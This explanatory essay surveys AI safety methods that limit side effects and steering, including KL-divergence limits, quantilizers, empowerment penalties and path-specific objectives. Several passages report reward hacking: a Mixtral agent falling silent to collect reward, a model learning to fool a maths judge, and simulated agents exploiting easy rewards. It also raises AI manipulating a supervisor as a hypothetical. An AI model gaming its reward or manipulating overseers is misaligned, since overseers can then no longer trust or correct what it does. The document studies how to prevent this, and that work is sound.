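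More training data hardly helps, because the theorem's bound does not depend on the amount of data. Data can only make new events rarer and harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The proof concerns an ideal reasoner that no one could build, so it is a reason for caution about real systems but doesn't predict what they will do.

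Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, another copy of the model played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent required hardly any further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. When another language model compared the conversations, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 88.7 percent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 84.7 percent of the time.

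Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make behavior that rare routine, so the agent had probably moved more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitated them. The researchers also found that longer conversations with the same total allowance contained at least as large a share of empty replies. Developers should therefore limit the total divergence, because the average per word can stay tiny even after one decisive change.

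Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, which restores the guarantee. The imitator can't be computed exactly, and nobody has a good approximation for large models. It may also refuse to act when the plausible models disagree, although its requests for help should become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues admit that staying this close to human behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

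Recent research on training has mostly moved toward penalizing something other than distance from the reference policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the per-token KL penalty as widely adopted, and proposes a looser constraint on the reward model's internal representation of responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward regions where the reward model is more accurate. It reports better results than a KL penalty in several experiments, including one where the model would otherwise have learned to fool the language model judging its mathematics. These methods reduce the harm from errors in the reward, but they don't limit how likely a given disaster can become.

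Two other papers show that the penalty's weight is as hard to set in training as in Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a KL penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, but a penalty that weak begins to pull the model back only after the probability of the best responses has fallen exponentially. *ARMOR* (2026) finds a trade-off between stability and improvement, and at an extreme weight the penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy alike.

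*ARMOR* also identifies a safety gap in this form of KL divergence, which penalizes a model for giving responses that the reference policy would rarely give but hardly penalizes it for dropping responses that the reference policy would sometimes give. If the reference policy asks for permission in 5 percent of conversations, a model that never asks can have a divergence of only 0.05 nats.

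## Limiting the steering itself, and the uses left for an impact penalty

A badly chosen goal is dangerous because an agent steers the world toward it. An impact penalty limits this steering only indirectly, by penalizing the changes it causes. Some researchers have tried to limit the steering more directly, by restricting how much control an agent has, how thoroughly it searches for a plan, or what it can gain by interfering.

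### Penalizing control

Amodei and colleagues would rather keep a cleaning robot from carrying water near fragile electronics at all, whether or not it plans to pour any out. A measure that compares states of the world registers almost nothing until something gets wet. They therefore considered a penalty on empowerment, which is

max I(A; S′).

A is the agent's next few actions and S′ is the state of the world after them. I is their mutual information, which is how much someone who saw only the later state would learn about the actions. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions. If eight possible actions lead to eight different states, the observer can always tell which one the agent took, so the empowerment is 3 bits. If all eight lead to the same state, it is zero. An agent locked in a small room has less empowerment than one with the key.

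Researchers more often reward empowerment than penalize it, and the reward leads agents to avoid walls and pick up keys. Amodei and colleagues concluded that a penalty "would not quite work", because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world more than how much the agent changes it. In their example, an agent can choose whether to press a button that cuts power to a million houses. It has two options, so its empowerment is at most one bit. An agent that can set a lamp to any of 1,024 colors has 10 bits, so its penalty would be ten times as large. Empowerment is also at its maximum if someone in the room writes down everything the agent does, even if nobody ever reads the notes.

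KL divergence handles the button better because it depends on how likely a blackout already was. If the chance was one in a million, pressing the button has an impact of 13.8 nats. But an agent that merely stands beside the button has no impact yet, and Amodei and colleagues hoped to catch that situation. Attainable utility preservation can catch it if one of the auxiliary goals depends on the power supply.

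A penalty on empowerment can also cause damage. An agent that can either break a vase or leave it whole has one bit of control over it. Breaking the vase removes that control and so lowers the agent's penalty. Rewarding empowerment would discourage irreversible damage like this, but Krakovna and colleagues expect it would also make the agent interfere with what people are doing.

The result also depends on how many steps ahead the designers look. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* objects that this number is arbitrary and that empowerment can jump when it changes. Suppose an agent needs four steps to reach a control panel and choose one of its 1,024 settings. The panel adds nothing to the agent's empowerment if the designers look three steps ahead, but the empowerment is at least 10 bits if they look four steps ahead.

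### Stopping short of the best plan

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting the search instead. An ordinary optimizer picks the action with the highest expected score. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction f of that distribution.

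Let B(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and P(a) the quantilizer's probability. An action outside the best fraction has a P(a) of zero. An action inside it has a P(a) of B(a)/f, because the quantilizer spreads a total probability of 1 over actions that had a total of f. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than B(a)/f. So for every action

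P(a) ≤ B(a)/f.

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up the actions gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/f) Σ B(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/f times what it would be under the trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that samples from the best tenth, which does at most 10 times the expected harm, and one that samples from the best hundredth, which does at most 100 times. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm scores higher. If no action may become more than 1/f times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, the best an agent can do is raise the highest-scoring actions to that limit until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

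This limit is much stricter about rare disasters than a limit on KL divergence, because it applies to each action separately. KL divergence is an average, so an agent can concentrate its whole allowance on one outcome. A quantilizer with f at 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the trusted distribution. An agent free to use those 4.6 nats in any way could raise the chance of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to about 38 percent, but the quantilizer can raise it to at most 0.01 percent. Raising a task's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.9 requires an f of about 0.0011, which limits the chance of the same catastrophe to at most 0.09 percent. A KL limit loose enough for that task allowed 48 percent.

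The limit also makes some of the tricks that defeat impact measures unlikely. If the trusted distribution hardly ever includes curing cancer by increasing some other fatal illness, a quantilizer will hardly ever do it either. An agent that only aims for a good enough score might build a powerful optimizer to get it, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if people rarely would.

All of this depends on the trusted distribution. Suppose 90 percent of the plans a person might try are ordinary and score 0.3, 9.9 percent are good and score 0.8, and 0.1 percent are drastic and score 1.

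| Fraction f | Average score | Chance of a drastic plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the person) | 0.35 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

The best setting is near 0.1. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the drastic plan ten times as likely and adds only 0.02 to the score. If drastic plans were more common than good ones, no setting would be both useful and safe. The problem is worse with the learned imitators that Cohen and colleagues studied, because they give some probability to actions that the people they imitate would never take.

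MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer that chooses from the best tenth of actions ten times in a row can be ten billion times as likely as a person to take one particular sequence of actions. Ranking whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but the agent then does only as well as the best tenth of the plans a person would have tried. One critic argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that has to describe its plan in about log₂(1/f) bits, or about 10 bits when f is 0.001. The critic therefore considered quantilizers a version of restricting an AI's input and output, an older idea that MIRI had already found unsatisfactory.

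Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when the part of the goal that the designers left out can be good as well as bad. Let U be the reward they wrote down and I the value of everything they omitted. Carey assumes that the average of I over the trusted demonstrations is at least −k, because a teacher may forget to mention a mistake but shouldn't often make it. If I can never be higher than c, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least

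E[U] − k/f − c(1 − f)/f.

Suppose k is 0.01 and f is 0.1. If the omitted part can only be bad, c is 0 and the quantilizer loses at most 0.1. If the omitted part can be as good as 1, the quantilizer could lose 9.1. This is because the trusted people may do frequent small harms that occasional large benefits make up for, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and drop the benefits. If there is no limit on how good the omitted part can be, there is no guarantee. The online essay *when to use quantilization* argues that this unlimited case is the right model for a fully general, autonomous AI, since its actions could have complicated effects on the entire future. In that case only plain imitation has a guarantee, though a quantilizer might still suit narrower tasks where it is enough to do somewhat better than a person.

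Carey's analysis also counts against subtracting a penalty from the score. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations usually settles on one action. If the actions form a continuous range, each single action has probability zero under the trusted distribution, so settling on one makes it infinitely more likely, and the possible loss has no limit. A quantilizer avoids this by choosing its action at random.

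Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a reward that was easy to exploit. A car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, so the fully optimizing agent parked on the right-hand hill. A hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the optimizing agents in all three games. The quantilizer with f at 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory's guarantee applied only to pinball, so these results give it little support. Carey's quantilizers learned from samples of the trusted behavior and only approximated the right distribution, which may explain part of the gap.

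### Removing the reason to interfere

Another approach changes what the agent can gain from its search without changing the search itself. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider variables that an agent should not use as a means to an end, such as a person's political beliefs. They call such a variable delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The agent maximizes only the part of its reward that doesn't come through the delicate variable.

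Suppose an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The designers could penalize pushing, but in realistic cases they can't write down everything they would object to. Farquhar and colleagues instead score each action a by

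E[reward | a, Z = Z₀],

where Z is the delicate variable, here the person's position, and Z₀ is the value it would have had if the agent had taken some default action. With the person's position fixed on the path, the short way is worth nothing, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because its actual situation has changed.

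This approach handles Filan's data center without measuring impact. In that example, a penalty on displaced air molecules failed at every weight to make the system prefer ordinary cooling to an ice age. If the designers list the climate as delicate and calculate the score as though it stayed at its default, the ice age scores 0 and the system chooses ordinary cooling. It also gains nothing by sending hurricanes to industrial countries. Random changes to the weather neither raise nor lower its score. Similarly, an AI that evaluates tomorrow as though the supervisor's request were already settled gains nothing by manipulating the supervisor tonight.

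Armstrong and Levinstein's two AIs, each choosing as though the other were off, use the same idea and share its main weakness. The designers must in effect list the routes to block, and a capable system may find one that is not on the list. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to draw a causal graph of a real situation, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally can't measure these effects, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also need a default, which can be a trusted policy, a rule for how the delicate variable usually changes, or its starting value.

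Removing the incentive to change a variable doesn't stop the agent from changing it. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more active. An ordinary system gradually attracted predictable users and made their tastes more predictable. When the researchers scored the system as though it had not affected tastes, tastes still drifted, but less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and an accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing people what they already like.

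The method is therefore safe only if accidental effects on the delicate variable are unlikely to be bad, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already resist pressure from many directions. But if the article that most interests a reader also tends to radicalize them, even a system with no incentive to change political beliefs will radicalize people. How to prove that a variable is stable remains an open problem, though one bad example is enough to prove that it isn't.

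### Reading the system's aims

Filan has said that he is probably most excited about using transparency techniques, which examine a system's internal workings, to find out whether it is deliberately optimizing for a part of the world it should leave alone, such as the people who will be alive in the distant future. The method would distinguish a hurricane the system caused on purpose from one it caused by accident by looking for the aim, without needing a baseline or a list of routes.

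Filan also said that a major drawback of the method is that it may require several philosophical advances in understanding what it means for something inside a system to refer to a thing in the world, and a better understanding of what optimization is. In the example of the cook who makes breakfast for a voter, a cook who always makes what the voter likes and a cook who wants one party to win may both know how each breakfast affects the vote, so finding that knowledge inside them doesn't distinguish them. An examiner could alter a cook's beliefs about these effects and see whether the breakfast changes. This would identify the partisan cook, but also flag a cook who takes care not to influence elections. The examiner has to find out what the cook is trying to do with the knowledge, and then decide whether that is acceptable.

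### Harm that nobody aims at

Even a perfect test for deliberate steering would miss ordinary carelessness. The robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room isn't trying to break it, and a factory AI that releases poison because the cheapest process produces it isn't trying to poison anyone. Limits on impact and limits on steering therefore catch different harms.

| Harm | Impact measure based on probabilities | Quantilizer | Path-specific objective |
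|---|---|---|---|
| A factory releases poison as a by-product | Registers it if toxicity is on the list of variables | At most 1/f times as likely as under the trusted distribution | No restraint |
| An AI sends hurricanes to industrial countries | Registers a large impact | Very unlikely if people would hardly ever do it | No reason to do it if the weather is on the list |
| A cook chooses breakfasts to tip close elections | Registers 0.69 nats for each evenly balanced election | Little restraint, since both breakfasts are common | No reason to do it if votes are on the list |

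In a 2019 discussion that Turner started about the case against impact measures, Abram Demski compared these failures. Demski expected that a quantilizer might cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact system would try hard to avoid one, but thought negligence was the easier problem to solve. An agent under an impact penalty still searches just as hard for plans whose effects the measure doesn't count. This is a good reason not to rely on an impact measure alone, but it also suggests combining the methods. If an AI has little to gain from a harmful plan, or searches less thoroughly for one, a gap in the measure is less likely to matter. The measure can then catch careless damage, which is easier than stopping an agent that is looking for ways around it.

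### What impact penalties might be for

People who disagree about impact penalties often have different uses in mind. Matthew Barnett, writing on the Alignment Forum, distinguished four. One is to correct for mistakes in an AI that is learning human values. The penalty would shrink as the AI gathered evidence about what people want, so it might begin by doing the laundry and the dishes and later run a company. This requires a method of learning values that works, and Barnett was not very optimistic about the ambitious versions.

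Barnett next considers using an impact penalty during testing. Training searches through many possible models and may find one that is itself an optimizer with an unintended goal. A penalty built into the models' own objectives would limit what such a model tried to do before its developers understood it. But to add the penalty, the developers would have to be able to read and edit each model's objective, and they might then be able to remove the bad goal itself.

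A third use is to limit an AI that does one job. An AI that only answers questions should give people accurate information without shaping the world through its answers, and an impact measure might mark the boundary between the two. Another AI might carry out a single important task that gave people more time to solve the rest of the problem. Most of the literature is about this use. It is also the use most exposed to competition. Barnett expected that a low-impact AI might be unable to compete with systems without that limit. No AI developer appears to have reported in 2025 or 2026 that it trains or runs a system with a formal penalty on side effects or gains in power. The closest thing in common use is the KL penalty in RLHF.

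Finally, research on impact might make people less confused about related ideas, even if no one ever uses a penalty. Turner was most excited about this use, and not very excited about restraining advanced AI with impact measures, partly because of competition between developers. The work had led to a formal account of power-seeking and to the SafeLife result, in which a single auxiliary goal was enough to avoid side effects. Turner would have found that result hard to believe two years earlier, and took the surprise as a sign that something was wrong with researchers' models of such environments. Theories that fail to predict such a result do need work, but improving them benefits research and doesn't make any particular AI safer.

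### A penalty in the reward and a goal in the system

Turner later added a reservation to this work. It had treated a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, which Turner now considers a mistake that can seriously distort people's understanding of how AI works. In many cases, a reward acts more like a learning rate for a single piece of training data. A simple reinforcement learning rule shows why:

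Δθ = η × r × ∇ log π(a).

Here θ stands for the system's parameters, r is the reward, π(a) is the probability the system gave to the action it took, and η sets the step size. The update makes that action more likely if r is positive and less likely if r is negative, by an amount proportional to r. If the designers set r to u − μR, a large impact weakens or reverses the update. The trained system has whatever habits the updates produced, and it need not calculate R or care about it.

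The penalty therefore reaches only behavior that occurs in training. If an opportunity for a drastic plan arises once in a million episodes and training lasts 100,000 episodes, there is about a 90 percent chance that the penalty never affects that plan. The system might have learned a general caution that covers the plan, or it might have learned only to avoid specific side effects seen in training, such as breaking vases.

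This also weakens some of the arguments against impact penalties. The worry that an AI would freeze the weather to keep its measured impact low depends on the AI trying to maximize u − μR, which a trained system may not do. But the hope that an AI will use one broom because an army of brooms scores worse depends on the same assumption.

The objection doesn't apply to a penalty that operates while the system makes decisions. Overman and Bayati's penalty and Cohen and colleagues' limit on KL divergence both work this way. A quantilizer's sampling rule is also part of how it makes decisions, though the guarantee weakens if a network has to learn the rule by imitation, as in Carey's experiments. These designs limit what the system does, so they don't depend on its goals.

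### The pessimists and the replies

Turner started the 2019 discussion after Oliver Habryka, who had recommended a grant for Turner's research, wrote that impact measures were very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Habryka had endorsed how Turner worked but not his research direction. Turner asked why people were pessimistic. Some doubted that anyone could measure impact well, and others doubted that even a good measure would help much.

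Filan belonged mainly to the first group. Because any computer that does important work has butterfly effects, a useful measure would need a description of the world close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. Building that description might take as much human input as teaching the AI human values, which would make the impact measure unnecessary. Filan called this an impression more than a belief. Krakovna shared much of the concern but asked only that an impact measure be easier to design than a full account of human values. Krakovna's example was a method that infers what people care about from the state of the world when the AI arrives, with no other human input. A room full of intact vases suggests that people have been avoiding them.

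Rohin Shah had argued earlier that year that three requirements for an impact measure conflict: it should be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and let the AI do useful work. He thought designers had concentrated on the first two and said little about the third. Krakovna's answer relaxes the first. Wei Dai thought that attainable utility preservation had relaxed the second by aiming to prevent only catastrophic side effects. An AI that was safe only in that sense could not be trusted to invent a better widget or advance someone's career, because it might do serious damage short of catastrophe. People would have to reserve it for reducing risks to humanity's survival, where lesser damage might be worth accepting.

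Another commenter objected that a penalty works only if the designers get both the goal and the impact measure right. If the goal greatly overvalues some outcome, the AI will accept a large impact to get it, even when that impact is measured correctly. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper bound on the task score answers most of this objection, because no mistake in the goal can then make an impact above 1/μ worthwhile. A mistake in the impact measure is more serious. Demski pointed out that adding a slightly wrong impact measure can make a goal worse, as in the chemical plant, where the penalty led the AI to choose the poison. A safety measure should at least do no harm, and a quantilizer comes closer to that, since its expected harm is at most 1/f times the trusted level.

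Paul Christiano's objection would apply even to a perfect measure of impact. He expected the most likely disaster to be gradual, with AI changing the world faster and faster while people understand less of what is happening and can't realistically slow down. People will want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage new technology, and none of that is low-impact. Christiano could not see how the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the intended ones. He thought low impact would be useful if everyone had decided not to transform the world and feared doing so by accident, but he considered that quite unlikely. Limiting each system's impact gives little protection against this kind of disaster. Each AI's baseline includes everything the other AIs are doing, so all of them could stay within their limits while the world changed completely.
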